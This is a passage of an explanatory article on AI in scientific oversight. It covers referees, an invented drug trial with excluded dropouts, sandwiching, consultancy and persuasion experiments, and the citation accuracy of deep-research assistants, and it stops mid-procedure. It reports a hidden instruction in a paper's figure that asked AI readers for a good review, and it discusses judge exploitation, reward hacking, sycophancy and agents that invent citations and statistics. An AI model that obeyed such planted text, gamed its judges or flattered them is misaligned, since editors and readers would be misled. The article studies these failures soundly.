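# AI in scientific oversight: advisers, evidence gatherers, debaters and reviewers

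## What scientific oversight is and where AI systems enter it

Scientific oversight is deciding whether a scientific claim, paper or result deserves belief, publication or use. A journal editor does it when she accepts a manuscript, and a doctor does it when he changes what he prescribes after reading a trial. The person who decides is called the judge, though in some recent experiments the judge is an AI model. The judge tries to reach the correct answer, called the ground truth. Experimenters who study oversight know the ground truth and hide it from the judge to count how often the judge is right. Working scientists don't know the ground truth, and they rely on several slow and partial ways of checking one another.

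AI systems now write papers and proofs that somebody has to check, and people also use AI systems to do the checking. This help works if the judge is right more often with it than without it.

### How scientists check claims now

Before a paper is published, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, called referees, who read it, list its faults and recommend acceptance or rejection. Few referees repeat the analysis, so they mostly judge whether the methods as described could support the conclusion. In Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, Roy Perlis, editor in chief of the journal JAMA+AI, says referees have been harder to recruit since the pandemic. The same article cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, in which about half of some 1,600 scientists reported using AI to help them review. Some authors have tried to exploit this. Retraction Watch's *‘Give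 this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction to AI readers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the colour of the graph, asking for a good review. The publisher retracted the paper.

Replication means that other researchers repeat the study with fresh data to see whether they get the same result. Re-running the original analysis on the original data is cheaper and catches errors in code and arithmetic, but it doesn't catch flaws in the data. Replication is expensive, and most papers are never replicated.

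In evidence synthesis, researchers collect every study they can find on a question, grade each for its weaknesses and combine the results, often by pooling the numbers in a meta-analysis. This depends on papers citing their sources accurately, and citations are becoming less reliable. In an audit reported by Retraction Watch, Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

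Criticism after publication catches some problems that referees miss. In April 2026 a psychology journal published a survey of 1,923 adults on how generative AI affects confidence at work. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, happened to notice that the bars in one chart did not match their labels. She raised her concerns on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and colleagues joined her. The journal retracted the paper after its sole author refused to share the data. By then the American Psychological Association had promoted it in a press release and *Time* had covered it.

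### An invented trial

A hypothetical paper reports that 18 of 60 patients on a drug relapsed, compared with 30 of 60 on placebo, and concludes that the drug prevents relapse. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.025.

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this one if the drug made no difference. Here it is about one in forty. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below one in twenty (0.05). People often misread the p-value as the probability that the drug works.

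According to the methods section, the investigators also assigned 68 patients to the drug, but the analysis excluded the 8 who dropped out. If those 8 count as relapses, the drug group has 26 relapses among 68 patients, the comparison group still has 30 among 60, and p rises to about 0.18.

A trial has authority because chance decides who receives the drug, so the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. Leaving out dropouts misleads because the remaining groups are no longer alike when people leave for reasons connected with the outcome. Patients often quit a drug because it isn't working or is making them ill. If they are left out, the drug group contains only those who did well enough to stay, while the placebo group still contains everybody. The standard remedy, intention-to-treat analysis, keeps each patient in the group that chance assigned, so the investigators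 must state what they assume about missing outcomes.

Counting all 8 as relapses is the harshest possible assumption. If four of them relapsed, p would be about 0.04; if five did, it would be about 0.06. Readers cannot know how many relapsed, so the trial leaves open whether the drug prevents relapse. A p-value of 0.18 does not show that the drug fails.

### When the judge knows less than the author

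The page contains everything needed to fault the invented trial, and a judge who knows about dropouts can find the problem in a minute. Without that knowledge, a judge could read the methods section five times and still pass it. Looking things up only partly makes up for missing expertise. Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to resist web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field spent an average of over half an hour per question with full web access and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. Specialists got 65% right.

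A judge in that position falls back on surface signs such as the author's reputation, a confident tone and good prose. AI systems can easily produce good prose whether or not the content is sound. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, concludes that they are better at producing research output than at verifying it. Generated code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, and fluent writing can hide unsupported claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that a benchmark score does not establish whether a result is valid, new or reproducible, since each of these needs its own kind of evidence.

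The clearest example in 2026 came from mathematics. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge built around proofs that experts can check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI first believed its proof of the second problem was likely correct, but now believes it is wrong after the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Scientific American reports that in a later round at least one AI answered six or seven of ten problems essentially correctly, but that people had to work extremely hard to separate the good proofs from the bad ones.

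On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Retraction Watch reports that it also revised 14 more. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and its answer described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". When two AI outputs disagree like this, a reader who cannot follow the proof has no way to choose between them.

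*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) turns this into a general objection. It argues that AI agents increase the volume of science while the capacity to check it stays constant, and that using AI to check AI only moves the problem. Anyone who distrusts the first system has the same grounds for distrusting the second, and so on until a human judges the work.

The objection holds for a checker that returns only a verdict, but it is much weaker when the checker points to something the judge can inspect. If an AI reviewer writes "the authors assigned 68 patients and analysed 60", the judge doesn't have to trust it, because the numbers can be checked in the methods section. Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, takes this furthest, although somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. According to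 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results in the October release came with such a check. A checker that reports no errors is a harder case, because it gives the judge nothing to inspect.

### The roles an AI system can take

- An adviser answers the question and defends its answer to the judge. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. In assigned consultancy the experimenters impose the answer that the model must argue for, which may be the wrong one; in open consultancy the model picks the answer itself.
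- A research assistant searches for sources, reads them and writes a cited summary. A source can exist and still fail to support the sentence that cites it, so these systems need a test of citation faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports the sentence.
- Debaters are two AI systems that argue against each other before a judge, each rewarded for winning the verdict, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than truths when a capable opponent is attacking them. In a variant, proposer and critic, one model gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it.
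- A critic or reviewer reads finished work and reports its faults, as a referee does, and some conferences and journals have begun to try such systems.
- A checker re-runs the work. It executes the code on the data, recomputes the statistics or verifies the proof mechanically, and hands the judge a result to compare with the published one.

### Sandwiching

AI researchers reached the problem of the outmatched judge from another direction, by asking how to train systems on tasks that people cannot easily grade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the results diverge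 from what they wanted. Refereeing involves a similar substitution, in which a specialist spends an afternoon reading a manuscript because nobody will pay for a replication. The research problem became known as scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills.

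A method for overseeing a system that no person can grade is hard to test, because no person can tell whether the method worked. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem, which she called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model and try to reach the judgements that the experts would reach. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the result.

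One reader replied to Cotra that people have run this experiment for centuries. When a business owner who knows no law works with a lawyer who doesn't know the business, the reader argued, the contract is usually worse than one drafted by someone who knows both. The danger of work that looks good to its supervisors without being good also came up in the discussion, and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem.

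Bowman and colleagues ran the first small version. They gave participants 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and a chat window with a language model that often made mistakes. The participants alone got 57% right, the model alone got 66% with the best prompt the researchers tried, and people and model together got 75%. A published estimate for experts was 90%. In a second task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. People alone got 49%, the model alone got 67%, and the two together got 77%.

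The result was encouraging but weaker than it looks. It rests on four participants per task, after the researchers removed one unusually strong performer from each group of five. They scored answers against existing labels instead of live experts, and they showed participants the right answer after each question, which no real judge would get. Participants also became overconfident. On MMLU, when their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

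*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the MMLU data and found that participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Hard questions also invite longer conversations, so this pattern does not prove that questioning the model was useless. The paper suggests that much of the gain could come from participants following a simple rule of answering the questions they know and otherwise accepting what the model says. This rule gives no protection once the model knows everything the judge knows.

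*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who commission software in plain language and cannot check the code. In science, its main limit is the supply of experts who can provide an answer key. Specialists missed a third of the questions on GPQA, and a new theorem may not have an answer key yet.

### Three measures that come apart

Verdict accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's final decision matches the ground truth. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of the judge working alone and the accuracy of accepting the AI's answers blindly. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people's accuracy on difficult two-choice questions rose from 55% to 71% after they talked with a model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answers. But a judge who always did so would catch none of the model's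 errors, and overall accuracy doesn't show this, so accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong should be measured separately.

Detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer reports. Nobody knows how many errors a real paper contains, so experimenters often use planted errors, which they insert on purpose. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, which are reports of an error where the work is sound. Suppose 10 papers in 100 mishandle dropouts, and an AI reviewer reports the fault in 9 of those 10 and also in 18 of the other 90. Its detection rate is 90%, but two thirds of its reports are wrong. Good detection also does not guarantee a good verdict. If the reviewer lists the missing 8 patients eleventh among fourteen comments, below one about a figure's font size, the editor may well accept the paper.

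User preference measures whether people like the assistance, find it helpful or would use it again. A clear summary of the invented trial that repeats the authors' conclusion would please most readers and leave them misinformed. Readers can also dislike work that turns out to be sound. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of OpenAI's October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, however, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable.

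The gap widens when developers train a model on its judge's approval. The model may then learn judge exploitation, which means winning the verdict through the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. In training, this is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, as when the cleaning robot hides the mess under the rug. The judge's confidence is a poor safeguard. Recchia and colleagues had 106 people spend about 20 minutes per question checking a model's answers online, and the participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

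## The single adviser: one model that answers and defends its answer

A person takes part in a consultancy when they ask a chatbot whether a drug trial holds up, read the reply, ask a follow-up question and then decide. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most users are in this position, since they typically review one model's answer and decide whether to accept it. This way of using AI in oversight requires the fewest resources, so any more elaborate arrangement should have to outperform it.

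Many experiments compare their method with assigned consultancy, in which the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. This even split is convenient for statistics, but it makes the adviser artificially bad. A judge who believed everything the adviser wrote would be right 50% of the time, however much the model knew. Suppose the same model is right 75% of the time when it picks its own answer. A new protocol that brought judges to 65% would comfortably beat assigned consultancy, but the judges would do better by simply accepting the model's own answer. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of AI judges, used a form of consultancy that did not force the adviser to defend false answers.

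*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) introduced the term in its title for a stricter version, in which the model picks a side and justifies it, an evaluator rates how likely that side is to be correct, and the rating becomes the model's reward in training. Roger argues that this can work even with a deceptive model. If the best available case for the right answer convinces the evaluator more than the best case for the wrong one, a model trained to convince will learn to choose the right answer. If the case for the wrong answer is more convincing, the same training favours the wrong answer.

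One commenter on the post, who had used the fifty-fifty design, agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline but worried that judges would stop paying attention once the model became reasonably trustworthy. Another doubted that truth has any advantage when a non-expert hears only one side. One can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one might accept either. This second objection seems right for questions far outside the judge's knowledge. Roger also observes that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings looks a lot like open consultancy, because raters tend to reward answers that convince them. If so, ordinary assistants already have this problem.

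### How a single adviser can mislead

In the invented trial, the investigators left the dropouts out of the drug group. An adviser that judges the trial correctly might write that the paper doesn't establish that the drug prevents relapse, because the investigators analysed only 60 of the 68 patients assigned to the drug, and the p-value rises above 0.05 if five or more of the missing eight relapsed.

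A mistaken adviser might write that the drug prevents relapse. It would add that 30% of treated patients relapsed compared with 50% on placebo, that the p-value is 0.025, and that leaving out people who stopped treatment is a recognised method called per-protocol analysis. Each supporting statement is defensible, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Another adviser might overcorrect, report the worst-case p-value of 0.18 and conclude that the drug is useless.

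These answers would all sound equally confident and contain accurate numbers. A judge who doesn't know why dropouts matter can't tell which adviser understands the trial, and asking for more detail may only produce more detail of the same kind. The adviser can also bury the relevant fact. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments with human advisers in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured important evidence. The paper proposes letting the judge accept an answer only if it passes specific checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through.

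The adviser may also lean towards what the judge already believes, a tendency called sycophancy. If a judge asks, "This drug looks very promising, is the trial sound?", the adviser may mention the p-value first and the missing patients last, or not at all. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, list sycophancy among the behaviours that unreliable human feedback can reward. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs. Neither warning is a measurement of the effect in an adviser. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but didn't tell the models, so the models could not tailor their opening arguments to those beliefs.

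The judge's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and remember information that supports what one already thinks, makes the problem worse. A judge who has read the adviser's wrong answer might search for "per-protocol analysis", find a textbook that describes it as a standard method, and feel that the answer has passed a check, even though the textbook has no information about whether this trial can support this conclusion.

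### Two experiments with human judges

Recchia and colleagues tested open consultancy with people who knew little about the questions. Their version was weaker than Roger's because the model wasn't trained specifically to convince. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language. Both experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, and the researchers picked questions on which the model's answers were right 75% of the time.

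In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which the researchers hoped would counter confirmation bias. Some participants also knew of a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies, but knowing about it made no detectable difference.

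People who only talked with the model ended up at 69%, significantly below the model's own 75%, and those who had also read the two arguments reached 73%. The improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right, so overall accuracy may not change much.

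Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also gave about 100 wrong answers to questions the model had got right. A judge is more accurate than the adviser only if he corrects more errors than he introduces, which gets harder as advisers improve. If he corrects three in eight of the adviser's errors, as these participants did, he breaks even with a 75% accurate adviser when he rejects one in eight of its right answers. With a 95% accurate adviser, he breaks even when he rejects only about one in fifty.

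Even the 72 successes overstate the judges' skill. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies, which is closer to real oversight. The remaining 12 included slips, prior knowledge and conversations that yielded nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues caution that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

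The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants stated an initial probability, read an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. They all knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

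One Lojban item illustrates the difficulty they faced. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 went through the sentence phrase by phrase, translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose the option with *klaku*. The suggested research sensibly began with the exact meanings of those two words, but it also covered the opening phrase, which was the same in both options.

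The lists didn't help. People who received them got 73% right and people who didn't got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first wave of 67 participants, the lists appeared to do harm, with 72% right for people who had them and 74% for people who didn't. That gap disappeared in the second wave of 39, who also earned $15 for each correct answer. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of what good research guidance could do.

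The more important finding for scientific oversight is that participants' confidence in wrong answers grew when they did their own research, even among those paid for accuracy. The research did help somewhat, since they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Their written explanations suggest why their confidence still grew. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation, including one who wrote, of a wrong answer, that "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Failing to find an objection after 20 minutes in an unfamiliar area of law is weak evidence that none exists.

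Another ten people did the same research without any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among assisted participants. The advice may have moved the scores of both weak and strong researchers closer to the model's own 75%, though ten people are too few to establish that.

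### Whether later studies change the picture

In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test, with human judges and a frontier model as adviser, in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. As of October 2026, no clear counterexample has appeared. Carro and colleagues used human judges and a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges went from 51% before the consultancy to 49% after it. But they assigned the adviser's answers, so the result is little evidence about an adviser that is free to choose its own.

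Jain and colleagues come closest to a counterexample. They built an AI checker that searched the web to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, and it was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. They let the checker decide alone wherever it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, so the combined system's overall accuracy was 89.3%. That rose to 91.3% when the people could see the evidence the checker had found.

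People relied too much on the checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy improved where the checker was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. This is evidence against letting an adviser argue its case, at least on sentences the adviser is unsure about. It doesn't clearly favor the evidence-only display over open consultancy, because much of the gain came from choosing which sentences people would judge. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading displays became harmful.

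A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), also points to over-reliance. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deception by AI models. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order, with a short rationale for each but without the model's confidence. Accuracy, measured by the most common answer among three people, fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on questions the model got wrong on its own it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On two of the datasets, people who picked from the list rarely chose the correct candidate when the model had ranked another one first, even though they could not see the ranking.

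The drop did not show up in overall accuracy. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. The finding also doesn't contradict the benefit that Recchia and colleagues saw from showing both arguments, because everyone they compared had talked with the model, whereas Shi and colleagues compared assisted people with unassisted ones.

### How far one model can move people

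*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which a model was asked to be as persuasive as possible, unlike in the earlier experiments. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

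The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points, compared with 12.9 points for the AI systems. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, a conversation with an AI system raised donations by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 points. This fading would do little to protect a journal, where an editor may decide the same day.

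These numbers don't show whether AI advice makes judgements better or worse, because the policy positions had no answer key. The researchers told the models which side to argue, as in assigned consultancy. Persuasion pulls a judge's accuracy towards the adviser's, so a persuasive adviser that is usually right would improve many judges' verdicts, but its remaining errors would be harder to catch.

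More worryingly, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained more of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (89%) than the number of accurate claims did (75%). Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

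Volume appears to be a large part of the explanation. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A short answer with two checkable facts may therefore be safer for a judge than a long one with thirty. However, the experiment measured attitudes and did not test whether shorter advice produces more accurate verdicts.

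## Research assistants that gather and summarise evidence

A research assistant gives the judge an argument, as a single adviser does, but also gives her the sources behind it so she can examine them. The large AI companies sell such systems as "deep research". The user types a question, waits, and receives a long report with many links. Other systems, such as OpenScholar, search only scientific papers. Suppose a doctor asks one of these systems whether the drug in the invented trial prevents relapse.

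### From the question to the cited summary

The system first turns her question into search queries, perhaps one for trials of the drug and one for reviews of similar drugs. Details can get lost in this step. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. If the doctor asked about elderly patients and the queries don't mention age, the results may not fit her patients. A system may also skip the search and answer from what it learned in training. When the researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

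Next the system runs the queries, and it can miss studies at this step. Amani and colleagues found that the search engines behind these chatbots return a limited number of results and favour particular websites. Suppose a second, larger trial of the drug kept every patient in the analysis and found no benefit. If the search misses that trial, the later steps cannot recover it unless the system searches again.

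The system then ranks the passages it found, because it usually has more than it can read closely. A common method converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this score reflects shared subject matter and ignores the direction of the evidence. Papers that find a treatment effective and papers that find it ineffective mention the same treatment and symptom, so both score well. Ranking therefore does not ensure that the model reads a balanced selection. Eight of the ten closest matches could happen to be favourable, for example.

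Research assistants often read less of their sources than their reports suggest. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the logs of two systems that had each written 65 reports. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest they relied on search results, which in Luna's case were extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract of that length from the invented paper would probably include the two relapse rates and the p-value but not the 8 missing patients, who are mentioned in the methods section.

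The model then merges what it has read into a few conclusions. In doing so, it can turn a careful finding such as "fewer relapses among patients who completed treatment" into "the drug prevents relapse". It also adds citations, which can give an address that never existed or point to a real paper that doesn't support the sentence. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence claiming that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage stated only that developers train word embeddings, which represent words as numbers, on data that may be sensitive.

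Some systems check the draft as a final step. This can catch a sentence that doesn't match its source, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewing component often works from the same evidence as the writing component. In that case, it can confirm that the draft agrees with the evidence but can't detect that the search missed a larger trial.

### Existence, faithfulness and completeness

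A summary's references need to lead to real sources (citation existence), and those sources need to support the sentences that cite them (citation faithfulness). The summary also needs to be complete, which means it includes any evidence that would change its conclusion, whether that evidence is in a cited source or in one the system never found.

Suppose the assistant tells the doctor, "In a randomised trial, 30% of patients on the drug relapsed, compared with 50% on placebo (p = 0.025)." The paper exists and reports these numbers, so the sentence passes checks for existence and faithfulness. It still misleads her because it omits the 8 patients who dropped out. If the summary also omits the larger trial, she has no reason to doubt the result. Even "the investigators concluded that the drug prevents relapse" would pass a faithfulness check, since they did conclude that.

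Completeness is much harder to measure. A program can test whether a link works, and a reader can compare a sentence with the passage it cites, but finding an omission requires knowing what else the summary should have contained. Singha Roy and colleagues observe that audits of these systems have mostly measured whether some source supports each claim. A system can do well on such audits and still mislead the doctor about the drug by leaving out evidence.

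### OpenScholar

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Seattle research institute Ai2, is the best-known attempt to build a research assistant for scientists. Asai, He and colleagues introduced it in *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. The team had first tried giving a language model Google's search data. Akari Asai recalls in a University of Washington release that the model might cite papers that weren't the most relevant, rely on just one paper, or pull from a blog post at random.

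The system draws on a collection of 45 million open-access papers instead of the open web. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature*, it searches an index of passages from the full text, so it can retrieve text from methods sections as well as abstracts. It ranks the passages, and a language model writes a draft with citations. The model then criticises its own draft, for example for covering only one kind of study. The system searches again if the criticism calls for more evidence, and the model revises the draft. The second search can find studies that the first missed if the model's criticism identifies the gap.

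To test OpenScholar, the team built ScholarQABench, a set of about 3,000 queries with more than 200 long answers written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with the experts' and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o, a much larger model, 70% of the time when the team ran it in the same pipeline and 32% of the time when it ran on its own. The University of Washington reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as the experts did.

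The jump from 32% to 70% is the most informative of these numbers, because the model stayed the same and only the search, feedback and citation steps changed. The preference over human experts is harder to interpret. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the AI answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words, depending on the version, compared with 424 for the experts. Raters may have preferred them for covering more ground, which is a real advantage, but Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments suggest that volume alone also sways people. The scientists chose the better answer, but nobody measured whether readers of either answer would reach a correct verdict on a disputed claim. According to Nature Asia (2026), the developers emphasise that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

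### Sources that do not exist

The OpenScholar team also found that GPT-4o fabricated 78% to 90% of its research citations without their pipeline. People still quote this figure, but it describes a 2024 model that wrote references from memory and shouldn't be applied to systems that search before they write.

Searching has reduced invented references but not eliminated them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as hallucinated if there was no copy. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% appeared never to have existed. The archive is incomplete,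 so some of the "hallucinated" pages may have been real.

The two deep research agents had a higher combined rate of hallucinated web addresses (10.7%) than the eight simpler systems that add web search to a chatbot (4.8%). Most of that gap is due to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's agent. The Google agent also cited the most addresses, 113 per question, so a long list of references doesn't show that the sources were carefully checked.

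In a second test, with 168,021 addresses and questions from 32 fields, the failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the fault is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of addresses confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. The program could not determine the status of about 10% to 20%, mostly because paywalls and blocks on automated visitors stopped it. When the researchers opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, most were live. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the same program but kept proposing addresses the program had already rejected.

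### Real sources that do not support the sentence

A citation's link may work even though the page doesn't support the claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced this kind of error through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several components, or agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the condensed material, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim may therefore be rewritten three times before anyone reads it.

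The researchers used a language model to compare sentences from each component with the material that component had received. The model checked for four faults: going beyond the inputs, which the researchers called hallucination; relying on material that had arrived without a citation; dropping the citations; and keeping too few of them. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

Components that handled one document at a time were the most reliable. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts that searchers copied from a single page had a fault, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several pages and 70.8% in the researchers' notes. The orchestrator's rate was lower, at 30.9%, but the tracing attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to it. Around 30% of those errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The tracing probably undercounts errors from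 the earlier components, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. If the orchestrator drops a citation, the tracing can miss that a researcher had already made up the claim.

AI-Q's citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them, MS-Agent's 28.5% and TrajectoryKit's 7.1%. MS-Agent scored low partly because it sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. A standard measure of report quality still rated TrajectoryKit about as highly as MS-Agent, so it is a poor guide to which system's citations support the text.

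Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other added an instruction not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to about 70% on a larger set of questions. The estimates have standard errors of three to four points, so the gain is promising but uncertain.

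### A statistical bound on what slips through

All these percentages depend on a person or program judging whether a passage supports a claim. To test how reliable that judgment is, Goo and colleagues had five automated verifiers check the same citations in answers from four open models, some of them running inside the OpenScholar and PaperQA2 pipelines. The share judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to as much as 18% with the strictest. Much of the difference came from strict verifiers rejecting sound citations. When the team compared three of the verifiers in detail, 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged as unsupported were accepted by another. A vendor's claim that only 3% of its citations fail therefore means little unless the vendor names the verifier.

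Their remedy is a guarantee that holds even for a mediocre verifier. The verifier gives every citation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim. The method then has four steps:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and sort the verifier's scores for them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the share α of unsupported citations that you are willing to miss.
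3. Compute *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and take the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. In new reports, flag every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

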